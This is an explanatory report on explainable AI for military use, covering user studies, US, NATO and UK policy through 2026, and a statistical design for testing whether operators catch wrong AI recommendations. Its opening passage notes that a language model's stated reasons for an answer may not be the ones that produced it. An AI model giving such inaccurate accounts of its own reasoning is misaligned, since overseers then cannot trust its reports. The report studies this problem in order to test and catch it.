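Nguyen and colleagues described a way to check the calculations. It replaces the measurements that supposedly mattered most with other realistic values and records how far the classifier's confidence in its classification drops. If the measurements really mattered, the drop should be large. The language model could still misstate a correct result, and checking for that would require comparing its sentences with the numbers they summarize.

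When a language model explains its own answer, there may be no such numbers to compare. The model writes the explanation as it writes any other text, by choosing words that are likely to follow what came before, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. These steps can influence the answer, but they may omit other things that influenced it.

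The program's two-network systems had the same weakness, but language models make it harder to notice. Readers can easily see that something is wrong when a saliency map highlights the sofa instead of the cat, but a well-written paragraph can give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. To check the explanation, the reader would have to change details of the case and see whether the AI's answer changes as the paragraph implies, much as Charles River's researchers did when they removed enemies from the game Amidar.

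### Experts and novices on a human-machine team

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied people who had to act alongside an AI in real time, whereas people in the drone study reviewed an AI's work afterward. In the study, which the US Air Force partly supported, a player worked with an AI teammate to build a house in the building game Minecraft as quickly as they could. The AI gathered materials and made parts, but only the player could build.

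The researchers compared a display with no explanation, one with a short phrase about what the AI was doing, and one with a decision tree showing the AI's current rules. The rules were simple enough to fit in a diagram with four possible outcomes.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both the phrase and the tree helped them understand the AI's decisions, and the tree also helped them predict what it would do next (*p* < 0.05). Oregon State's explanations of its tank agent had not improved people's predictions overall. Few modern AI systems have rules short enough to show in full, but the Minecraft tree showed all the rules the AI was following at the time. This is probably why it did better, since viewers didn't have to work the rules out from past decisions.

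In the second experiment, 30 people played with the AI. Paleja and colleagues split them into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices" based on how fast they had built the house alone.

| Display | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | Faster than with no explanation | Slower with explanations (both kinds combined) |
| Decision tree | No faster than with no explanation, and slower than with the phrase | Slower with explanations (both kinds combined) |

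Experts were also slower when the display added the AI's guess about what the player was doing. The researchers suggested that experts could already anticipate a helpful teammate, so reading the display only distracted them. Players overall rated the AI with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the AI with no explanation, although the tree made neither group faster.

These results support the program's finding that the effort of reading explanations can hinder performance, and suggest that the effect may depend on who is reading. That is a concern for DARPA, which wanted to serve experts. But the groups were small, the players were all between 18 and 23, and the researchers divided them into experts and novices only after seeing a gap in their building times. Even the novices had played the game for at least 20 hours. The AI was also dependable, because the researchers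 had tuned its rules to make it cooperate. With an AI that sometimes fails, experts might have more reason to read its explanations and be better able to act on them.

Participants in the Minecraft study needed experience with the game, and those in the drone study needed some knowledge of AI. Neither study required military experience, so the tasks resemble military tasks more closely than the participants resemble military users.

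### How many explanation methods are tested on people?

DARPA's requirement that every team test its explanations on people is still unusual. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a review from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, covers 18,254 papers on explainable AI from a research database. Only 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included such a test.

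The true share is probably higher, because the search terms didn't include "participants" or "user study", a common name for this kind of test. The total also includes papers that applied an existing explanation method and had no new one to test. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that about one in five of them evaluated explanations with users. Suh and colleagues replied to such doubts that even if they had missed nine out of ten tests, the share would be only 7%. The exact figure is uncertain, but most explanation methods are published without evidence that they help anyone.

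Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many tested little more than whether participants found the explanation explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad one.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies from leading conferences. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood the AI better, but only some of the studies that tested their understanding found an improvement. This confirms the program's experience that a user's sense of understanding is poor evidence of an accurate mental model. The effects on trust were also mixed.

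### Evidence instead of recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, blames results like these on the usual design, in which an AI recommends an answer and then justifies it. He argues that this encourages people to fixate on that answer. Many don't engage with the explanation, and those who do see mostly reasons to agree.

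Miller proposes an approach he calls evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each answer the user considers but doesn't recommend one. Suppose an analyst is looking at an image of two trucks parked side by side. A conventional system might report loading and highlight the open tailgates. With Miller's approach, the analyst could ask about both loading and a breakdown. The system might list the open tailgates as evidence for loading, and a raised hood as evidence for a breakdown and against loading. The conventional system's explanation might have left out the hood.

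Miller bases his case partly on studies of experts, who tend to think of a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence on each. Good experts also look for evidence against the option they prefer. His paper proposes a framework and a research agenda but does not test the idea in an experiment. The closest evidence it cites is from Buçinca and colleagues, who made people think harder before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before they saw it. This slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked these versions least. Participants in the drone study also decided first and still gave up many of their right answers, which suggests that deciding first is not enough by itself.

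The main objection to Miller's design is that it removes the AI's answer, which provides most of the benefit according to Haag's results. If the AI is much better than the user at a task, a user with only a list of evidence may do worse than one who accepts a recommendation. The evidence could also be wrong, and users might guess the AI's preferred answer from whichever list is longer. Miller limits his recommendation to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. An analyst's assessment of a possible weapons site might qualify, but a drone operator's response to an incoming threat would not. A fair test would give people evidence from the same AI with and without a recommendation, and count both the errors they caught and the right answers they missed.

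Other researchers question whether experiments should measure if people follow or reject an answer. In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues drew on their work with hospital AI systems to point out that doctors often follow part of a recommendation, or respond to a doubtful one by ordering another test. If a doctor took a wrong diagnosis seriously and ordered a test that revealed the real problem, an experiment that allows only "accept" or "reject" would still count the doctor as misled.

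Sivaraman and colleagues also noted that doctors use explanations to talk to patients and to justify decisions to colleagues. The intelligence analyst whose complaint inspired DARPA's program similarly needed to justify her recommendations. An explanation might help her do that without making her more accurate, but it would help her defend a wrong recommendation just as well as a right one.

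## What do defense rules say about explainability?

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to choose technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This is the directive's only use of the word "explainable", and it means that people must be able to explain the technology. The directive doesn't require a weapon to explain itself, whereas DARPA's program worked on systems that give users reasons for a decision.

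The directive doesn't define "relevant personnel". An engineer who can explain the targeting software from its design documents might satisfy the clause, even if the operator sees only a box around a target. Designers must provide an "appropriate" level of explanation, which depends on the harm that an unintended attack or an intruder in the system could cause.

### What operators and commanders must understand

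The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It requires several kinds of understanding for both.

| Who must understand | What they must understand | What provides the understanding |
|---|---|---|
| "Relevant personnel" | The technologies and data sources | A design they can audit and explain |
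| Trained operators | The system's status, what it will do, and what they have to do | The interface |
| Operators and commanders | How the autonomy works, what it can do and where its limits are, including when an enemy interferes | Training, tactics and doctrine |

The last row describes something close to what the XAI researchers called a mental model. The military services must review this training periodically and certify that operators have completed it. An explanation display might help meet the requirement, but a good course could meet it without one.

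Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. At the second review, the officials check that trained operators can readily understand the interface, that training is available, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that a demonstration has shown commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The checks cover explainability only indirectly, by requiring that any AI in the weapon be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI.

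The directive sets no method for measuring this understanding and no minimum level for it. It does assign a senior official to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. A program manager could therefore expect a limit on the failure rate eventually, but has no equivalent figure for how well an operator must know the weapon's weak points.

### The 2020 principles and the systems outside the directive

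The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, while DARPA's teams were still running experiments. The principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability, the principle that bears on explainability, requires relevant personnel to "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". It also requires methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. A system with no explanation feature could comply if its personnel understood it well enough and its records were good.

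In 2022 the department published its plan for putting the principles into practice, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with AI to be consistent with both the principles and the pathway, and tells two senior officials to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing them. The department thus recognized in 2023 that a principle such as "traceable" needed more detail before anyone could test a system against it.

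The principles matter most where the directive doesn't apply. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it covers neither of DARPA's original examples, the drone on a search mission and the software that sifts data for an intelligence analyst. It does cover software that points out or ranks targets if the software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but it is getting harder to tell which systems are covered. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders, and finds it unclear where they would fall in the department's definitions. A commander who approves such a plan may need an explanation more than a weapon operator does, since the commander usually has more time to read one.

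### Testing rules

Defense Department instructions and manuals set requirements for programs, while guidebooks show testers how to meet them, according to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centers. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which is done under realistic conditions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) covers the developmental testing that comes earlier. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems, completed in September 2025, includes a section on Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, 2025).

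The directive lists what weapons testing must establish. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and its AI must be robust. Engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly, and later changes must not weaken critical safety features. Testers must look for unexpected behavior that emerges when the parts work together. They might use explanations to find the cause of such behavior, but the directive's testing section doesn't require them to test whether an explanation is accurate or helps anyone.

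### What changed in 2026

Two documents from 2026 shifted US policy toward speed, reliability and control. The first is the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued in January. (The Defense Department has also used this name since an executive order of September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.) In it, the Secretary of War told officials that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The section on "Responsible AI" covers ideological bias in models and the limits that vendors place on lawful military use. Explainability appears only in a passing reference to "interpretable results" in the description of a deterrence project.

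The strategy requires the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new approach, though it doesn't revoke the 2020 principles or the 2022 pathway by name. It also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board could presumably waive its explainability clause.

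President Trump issued the second document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on June 5, 2026. It requires national security agencies to adopt AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its definition of controllability comes closest to requiring that operators understand a system, but it covers only the ability to monitor and correct the system's operation and outcomes. An operator could meet it by noticing that a drone is heading for the wrong valley and calling it back, without learning why it was heading there. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods and a training curriculum that covers what current AI can and can't do.

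| Document | Status as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI ethical principles (2020) and responsible AI pathway (2022) | Neither 2026 document revokes them by name, but officials must align AI guidance with the new strategy |
| National Security Memorandum 25 (2024) | NSPM-11 rescinded it, along with its associated guidance |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. No new version appears to be public |
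| Operational testing manual (2024) and testing guidebooks (2025) | Neither 2026 document revokes them by name, but the strategy orders officials to remove "blockers" in testing and certification |

Congress may set firmer rules that the department's board could not waive. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of "target selection data and logic". The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

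The records would mainly help investigators, though the directive doesn't single them out. The word "logic" could mean several things. For a system built on if-then rules, a log could list the rules that led to an attack. For a neural network, engineers could store the image, the software version and the network's confidence that it had found a tank, and still not know which features of the image mattered. To find out, someone would have to apply an explanation method afterward and check that its account was accurate.

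### NATO, the United Kingdom and the UN talks

"Explainability and traceability" is one of six principles for the responsible use of AI that NATO adopted in October 2021. Under this principle, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and the alliance or its members should have ways to review and validate them. The principle doesn't require an explanation for each decision, or specify who should find the application understandable or how to measure that. NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024.

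British policy goes further: in 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted "understanding" as one of its five principles for AI. The relevant people must appropriately understand both a system and its outputs, and designers must make the means of achieving this an explicit part of the system, so a training course added after the design is finished would not be enough. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring an explanation feature, although a clear display of the system's confidence and limits might also qualify. The principle sets no threshold for how much understanding is enough. The ministry issued its directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. The Cove, a professional development website for the Australian Army, summarizes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight".

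The UN talks on autonomous weapons have focused on control. Governments agreed in 2016 to set up a group of experts, which was still discussing draft text in 2025. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the UN had not reached the binding agreement it wanted, partly because governments disagree about how to define the weapons. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement supporting "meaningful human control", according to The Cove. That phrase might mean that operators must understand how a weapon chooses targets, or only that they must be able to limit where and when it operates and switch it off.

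### The case for requiring explainability

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended in 2021 that governments prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether it will distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A commander can't judge this without being able to foresee what the weapon will do.

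This argument supports requiring people to understand the weapon's effects, which is a weaker requirement than understanding its internal reasoning. A commander may know from long experience that a weapon attacks only active radars within a marked area, and know nothing about its software. But experience is a poor guide when conditions change, so understanding the reasoning matters more then. Suppose an AI has learned to recognize military trucks partly by the dirt tracks they usually drive on. It might pass every test on a military range and then select farm trucks on dirt tracks in a village. If a saliency map highlighted the track, a tester or a lawyer reviewing the weapon could discover the problem before anyone used it.

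Accountability is another difficulty. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts for individual tanks and breaks the laws of war in doing so, it is unclear whether anyone could hold the commander who approved the original target responsible. Supporters of explainability can argue that investigators should at least be able to find out why the swarm treated a given vehicle as part of the formation.

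The existing standard is vague, which strengthens their case. Just Security notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and that the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticized the directive for leaving the appropriate level unclear, and called for transparent reviews of autonomous weapons, limits on waivers, and national laws and a treaty to regulate the weapons. These proposals concern what the public and other governments can learn about a weapon, whereas an explanation feature informs the person using it, so a government could provide either one without the other.

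### The case for testing and training instead

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argued against relying on explainability. Wood pointed out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI and that others use AI simple enough to explain. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, could find and attack enemy radars by the early 1990s, and one sentence is enough to tell an operator what it attacks.

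Wood argued that when a system really is opaque, explanations mainly help the people who design and repair it, and that users benefit more from learning to work with the system as a team. Explanations may even do harm by giving users the impression that an explainable AI is less likely to make mistakes. Wood warned against expecting too much of explainable AI in the military but did not oppose it.

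Explanations also take time to read. An operator supervising a ship's defenses during a missile attack has seconds to decide whether to intervene. Reading reasons for each interception would be dangerous, so the operator's trust has to come from what the crew learned in exercises. Time is a much smaller problem for an analyst who can spend an hour on one image.

The preference for testing rests on the assumption that tests represent combat well enough. Suppose a weapon identifies its target correctly in all 300 test engagements. If the engagements are independent, testers can be 95% confident that the weapon's error rate is below about 1%, but only in conditions like those of the tests, and an enemy will look for different ones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that wants the Pentagon to adapt its testing to AI, cautions that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly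 with performance in operations.

Testing also needs money and time. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds, although the Senate draft makes that office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected. The 2026 strategy calls for the ability to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A new model may fail in different cases from the old one, so testers would have to repeat at least some of their work, and operators would have to revise what they had learned about when to trust the system. The new model's explanations might also differ from the old one's, so providing explanations doesn't avoid this problem.

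### Which of these claims can user studies test?

Some of the disagreement is about how people behave, which experiments like DARPA's can test. One claim is that operators judge an AI's answers better when they see its reasons. Haag's review found only a small average gain, which favors Wood, although few of the people in such experiments were military operators. Wood also warns of false assurance, and several experiments have found that explanations can lead people to follow an AI when it is wrong.

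The evidence on engineers and testers is more favorable to explanations. Charles River's researchers noticed that their Amidar agent's explanations made no sense, which led them to discover that it had memorized its moves. People using Oregon State's review procedure found real bugs by studying an agent's predictions. These results suggest that a rule for "relevant personnel" could be useful even if it did little for operators. They don't show that explanations help engineers more than they help operators, which would take an experiment with both groups using the same AI.

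Researchers could also compare an hour of training with an hour of explanations, or give investigators a simulated accident and see whether records of the AI's logic help them find the cause. DARPA's published studies did neither. Other factual questions need different tests, such as trials of a weapon to see whether it works in heavy smoke, or technical checks on the AI to see whether an explanation matches the AI's actual reasons.

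Experiments can't determine who should answer for an unlawful attack, how many mistaken attacks are tolerable, whether fielding a weapon a year earlier is worth a higher risk of error, or whether a government owes the victims of an attack an account of why it happened. Someone who thinks governments do owe victims this account can accept that explanations don't improve operators' decisions and still want the law to require them. The explanations would then have to be accurate and available to investigators, but operators might never need to see them.

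## How could a defense explainability requirement be tested?

An explainability requirement can describe either the system or the people who use it. One that describes the system might read, "The system shall provide an explanation for each recommendation." An inspector can check this in a minute by looking at the screen. But a saliency map that highlights most of every image would pass, as would a fluent paragraph unrelated to how the AI reached its answer.

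A behavioral requirement instead lists what trained operators must be able to do with the system: predict where it will fail, reject its wrong recommendations, and keep accepting its right ones. A display counts toward passing only if it helps them do this. A system with no explanations might pass if training taught operators its weak points. That would be a success for a program that wants explanations only to improve operators' decisions.

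In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense treats the use of AI as a design choice that should not be an explicit requirement. A program that requires an explanation feature has likewise chosen a solution before anyone has shown that it works.

A system could meet a behavioral requirement with false explanations, because operators might still make good decisions with them. Such explanations would be useless to someone investigating an accident. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes between testing whether an explainable system matches its specification and testing whether it works in actual use. It finds that research papers strongly favor the first. A program that needs accurate records for investigators has to do both kinds of testing.

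### What official guidance asks testers to measure

The 2025 guidebook comes close to describing a behavioral test. It reproduces a table from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) that lists 13 aspects of how people work with an AI system and what testers should do about each. For explainable AI, testers should state which definition they are using and measure how the explanations affect mission performance and operators' decisions. Other rows cover whether operators can predict the system's behavior and know its limits, and whether their trust matches its performance. CDAO's testing resources page links to the framework behind the table.

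The same table comes with a warning that no off-the-shelf measurements exist for explainable AI, so each program has to design its own.

Under the Department of Defense's December 2024 operational testing manual, testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system leaves the conditions in which it should perform as expected. They must also evaluate whether users recognize unexpected behavior and react in time. But the manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, which excludes the kind of agent that many of DARPA's autonomy teams studied, as well as chatbots that explain an AI's decisions.

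Neither document specifies how well operators must perform. Testers also have little practice with such measurements. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observed that testing has focused on the technology's performance and reliability rather than on how it is integrated with operators.

Some of the guidebook's advice on writing requirements is out of date because it refers to JCIDS, a process the department replaced in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Its more general advice still applies. For example, it warns against comparative requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because it is unclear whether the system has to match the average person or the best one. "Operators shall perform better with explanations" has a similar flaw, since it doesn't specify how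 much better, or better than what. Fixed limits on how often operators may accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones are easier to test.

### Work to do before the contract

Hoffman and colleagues, psychologists at IHMC, say in their ten recommendations that the agency should study the operators' work before a project begins and tell bidders what mental demands the system has to support.

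Suppose an agency wants software that examines satellite images and recommends whether to report a vehicle as a missile launcher. In interviews, analysts might say that they have three minutes per image, that decoys cause most of their mistakes, and that they have to defend each report to a commander. The agency would then know how much time to give analysts in the test and which errors to include.

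Interviews may also reveal that some people don't want explanations. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, including former military personnel. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had received. Several preferred to try the system on different cases and see what changed, or to ask the engineers who built it. They needed to know how an AI fails and misleads as much as how it works. The sample was small and not random, but the variety in their answers is a reason to specify the result and let bidders decide how to achieve it.

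Practitioners should also take the test. Hoffman and colleagues accept some novices as participants but consider experienced operators essential. The guidebook similarly says to assess training with representative warfighters, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. A contractor's best demonstration team may have spent months learning how the system behaves, while an ordinary analyst will not have. The guidebook suggests that the contract could require the government to supply typical users.

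Both sources also call for realistic test conditions. For the launcher software, testers could mix the test images into an ordinary shift's queue, with the usual interruptions and a few busy periods. An explanation that helps an analyst with ten minutes to spare may go unread when 30 images are waiting. The guidebook also mentions boredom, which matters if the AI is nearly always right and the operator has stopped expecting errors.

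The psychologists' last recommendation is to set a high bar, because operators have high standards. One stakeholder told them he would not use an AI system if he couldn't understand how it worked within ten tries. Another would reject a new tool unless people could succeed at 85% of the key tasks the first time they used it. Two people's opinions can't establish a general standard, but they suggest that operators may not use a system that takes weeks to understand. Testers could record each operator's first ten cases separately to see how quickly operators learn.

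Ten tries can give an operator false confidence in the AI, though. If it is wrong 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten random cases will contain no errors. The practice cases should therefore include some of the AI's typical errors.

### Why the test must include wrong recommendations on purpose

Rare errors also make the test slow. If the launcher software is wrong 5% of the time, an operator would have to review about 200 ordinary images to see ten errors, which would take ten hours at three minutes per image. Testers can cut this to two hours by giving each operator 40 images, ten with wrong recommendations and 30 with right ones.

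The wrong recommendations should be errors the AI really made. Testers can run it on archived images with known answers, collect its mistakes, and show each one with the explanation the system produced. If they invented errors instead, they would also have to invent the explanations, which might be easier to see through than the real ones. The operational testing manual already calls for test data that developers never see. Taking the images from such a set would stop a contractor from polishing the explanations for those cases.

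Testers should not tell operators that 25% of the recommendations are wrong, because that could make them unusually suspicious, but operators may notice anyway. A longer trial with some of the operators and few errors would help show whether they become less careful when the AI is usually right.

The test should also let operators request another image instead of accepting or rejecting a recommendation, since a real analyst can do so. Testers would need to limit these requests, because an operator who always asked for another image would never accept a wrong recommendation.

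Testing whether operators can predict the AI's failures needs a separate exercise. Before seeing any recommendations, operators could read short descriptions of new conditions, such as snow cover or vehicles under camouflage nets, and say whether they would rely on the AI there. Testers would count the failures that operators predicted correctly and those they predicted that didn't occur. Similarly, a drone operator could read descriptions of missions and choose which ones to delegate.

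### How many operators and cases?

Suppose the agency requires operators to accept at most 25% of the AI's wrong recommendations and at least 90% of its right ones. It needs both limits because operators could meet the first by rejecting everything and the second by accepting everything.

The limits should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If the AI is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, operators who just meet both limits will accept 12 or 13 wrong recommendations and reject 95 right ones. That could be acceptable if accepting a wrong report might start an attack and rejecting a right one only means taking a second look. For a task where delay is the main danger, the agency would want to require operators to accept more than 90% of right recommendations.

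A test samples only some of the operators' decisions, so its result will differ somewhat from their true rate. If *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of independent decisions, the margin of error is approximately:

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

The square root measures how much the result typically varies from one test to the next. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a range that contains the results of about 95% of such tests.

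Suppose that operators' true rate of accepting wrong recommendations is 25%. With 40 independent decisions, √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40) is about 0.068 and the margin is about 13 percentage points, so the test could easily give a result anywhere from 12% to 38%. With 200 decisions, five times as many, the margin only falls to about 6 points, because the sample size is under a square root.

These figures assume that every decision is independent, as if 200 different operators each made one. A real test might have 20 operators who each see ten wrong recommendations. Some people are more trusting than others, so an operator who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept the next. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if one of an operator's answers doesn't help predict the others and 1 if each operator always answers the same way.

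If operators accept 25% of wrong recommendations on average, a correlation of 0.2 means that individual operators' rates typically differ from that average by about 19 percentage points. Some would accept hardly any wrong recommendations, and others almost half.

Because answers from the same person partly repeat each other, 200 of them contain less information than 200 independent ones. If each operator makes *m* decisions and the correlation is *r*, the effective sample is:

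*effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here that is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 200 / 2.8, which is about 71. Putting 71 into the first formula gives a margin of about 10 points, compared with 6 if the correlation is ignored.

The formula also shows how best to spend a limited budget.

| Operators | Wrong recommendations each | Total decisions | Effective sample | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 | 10 points |
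| 20 | 40 | 800 | 91 | 9 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 | 8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 143 | 7 points |

Giving the same 20 operators four times as many cases narrows the margin of error by only about one percentage point. Spreading the original 200 decisions over 40 operators narrows it more. If the correlation between decisions by the same operator is 0.2, 20 operators can never provide more information than 100 independent decisions, no matter how many cases they judge.

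Cases can be correlated too. If all 20 operators see the same ten errors, one unusually convincing decoy among them may fool nearly everyone and raise the overall rate. Testers should draw each operator's cases from a larger pool so that the result doesn't depend on ten particular images.

### Setting the pass mark

A system could pass if operators accept no more than 50 of the 200 wrong recommendations in the test, or 25%. Under this rule, a system whose true rate is exactly 25% would pass only about half the time, and one with a slightly higher rate would often pass by chance.

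To be confident that the true rate is below 25%, the agency can subtract the 10-point margin and set the pass mark at 15%, or 30 out of 200. The table shows the approximate chance of passing under each rule when 20 operators each receive ten wrong recommendations.

| True rate of accepting wrong recommendations | Chance of passing with a 25% mark | Chance of passing with a 15% mark |
|---|---|---|
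| 10% | Over 99% | 92% |
| 15% | 99% | 50% |
| 20% | 85% | 15% |
| 25% | 50% | 3% |
| 30% | 18% | Under 1% |

The stricter mark protects the agency, but a contractor whose system meets the requirement, with a true rate of 20%, would fail 85% of the time. The contractor would need a true rate of about 10% to be fairly sure of passing. A larger test reduces both risks, because a smaller margin lets the agency move the pass mark closer to 25%. The contract should state the pass mark and the sample size as well as the limit, since the two sides can interpret "at most 25%" very differently.

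The limit for right recommendations raises the same issue. With 30 right recommendations for each of the 20 operators and the same correlation, the margin is about 6 points, so the measured result would have to be about 96% to show that the true rate is above 90%. There might be few systems that could meet both this requirement and the strict one for wrong recommendations. An agency that worries more about false reports than delays could require strong proof for the wrong recommendations and accept a measured result of 90% for the right ones.

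An average can also hide dangerously poor performance by individuals. Twenty operators could accept an average of 15% of the wrong recommendations while two of them accept half. Ten cases are too few to judge one operator precisely, but a very poor result is a good reason to give that operator more training and another test.

### What to compare the explanations with

If a system passes, operators can work with it, but they might have done just as well without the explanations. To find out, the agency could randomly assign operators to groups that use the same AI with different displays, including one without explanations.

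| Display | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Whether the explanations add anything to the AI's answers |
| Recommendation with a plain confidence score | Whether the explanations are better than a single number |
| Recommendation with explanations | Whether the full system meets the requirement |

The confidence score matters because it is cheap to build and quick to read. If operators catch as many errors when the screen shows only "62% sure" as they do with an explanation, the agency has little reason to pay for explanations for this purpose. The score has to be calibrated, though, so that about 62% of the recommendations marked 62% are right. Testers can check this on archived images without any operators.

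All three groups need equal training and practice. Otherwise, the group with explanations might do better because it got an extra hour of instruction about the AI. If the agency doubts that the AI helps at all, it could add a fourth group that works without AI.

Comparing two groups takes more people than checking one group against a fixed limit, because both groups' results are uncertain. With 20 operators in each group and rates near 25%, the margin on the difference is about 14 points. A test of this size would often miss a real improvement of 10 points.

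One solution is to have every operator use each display with different images. Comparing each operator's results across displays largely cancels out differences between trusting and skeptical operators. In the best case, this reduces the margin to about 8 points with only 20 operators. But operators may learn something from the explanations, such as that the AI confuses fuel trucks with launchers, and still use it when they switch to another display. Testers can vary the order of the displays and check whether it matters, but they can't make operators forget what they learned.

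### Cost, scarce operators and changing software

A program manager might object that this testing costs too much. In the example, each operator spends two hours judging 40 images at three minutes each. A group of 20 operators therefore needs 40 hours in total, and three separate groups need 120, not counting training. The agency also has to find archived images with known answers and pay people to run the test. Hoffman and colleagues cite a survey that attributed trillions of dollars in failed software purchases to systems that were hard to use or not useful. That figure covers software in general, so it doesn't show that testing explanations would pay for itself.

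It is better to test in stages. The agency can start with a pilot in which five operators each see ten wrong recommendations. If they accept 60% of them, the margin of error is about 23 points, which is imprecise but enough to show that the rate is well above 25% and that the display needs more work. Certifying a good display takes a larger test, which the agency can save for a system that has passed the pilot. The agency can also skip the comparison groups if it has already paid for the explanations and only needs to know whether operators are ready.

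Operators may be scarce as well as expensive. A specialized unit might have only 30, all busy. If the agency only wants to know about the unit's current members, testing 20 of them would cover most of the unit, which lowers the margin of error from 10 points to about 7. The margin would rise again as people leave and new ones arrive. The agency could also build the test cases into the training course that operators already have to take, so that each class adds to the evidence.

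Updates are the hardest problem. According to the guidebook, a model's performance changes every time developers retrain it with new data, and they generally can't predict how or by how much. An update can make the AI more accurate and still make its operators worse at working with it. Suppose the old launcher software failed mainly in fog, and analysts learned to distrust it there. A new version makes fewer errors overall and handles fog well, but it fails in snow. The analysts now reject good recommendations in fog and accept bad ones in snow.

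Repeating the full test after every update would be impractical if the department deploys new models within a month of their release, as its 2026 strategy demands. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a presentation prepared for the Pentagon's developmental testing office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) argue that testing should be a process that starts early in a system's life, not a single event. The operational testing manual also requires a plan to monitor the system and identify changes that may call for more testing.

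For the launcher software, the agency could keep a secret bank of several thousand images and run each new version on it automatically. This takes no operator time and shows whether the new version makes errors on different kinds of images than the old one did. If it doesn't, and the explanations look much the same, a check with a few operators may be enough. If it does, the agency should tell operators about the new weak points and repeat the test before operators rely on the update. The contract should define how large a change requires a new test, because managers who are behind schedule will be tempted to call every change small.

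Under this process, a small retest could still miss a problem. For example, an update might leave the AI's errors unchanged but make its explanations more persuasive, which only a test with people would reveal. The agency would have to choose between accepting that risk, testing more often, and updating the system less often than the technology allows.
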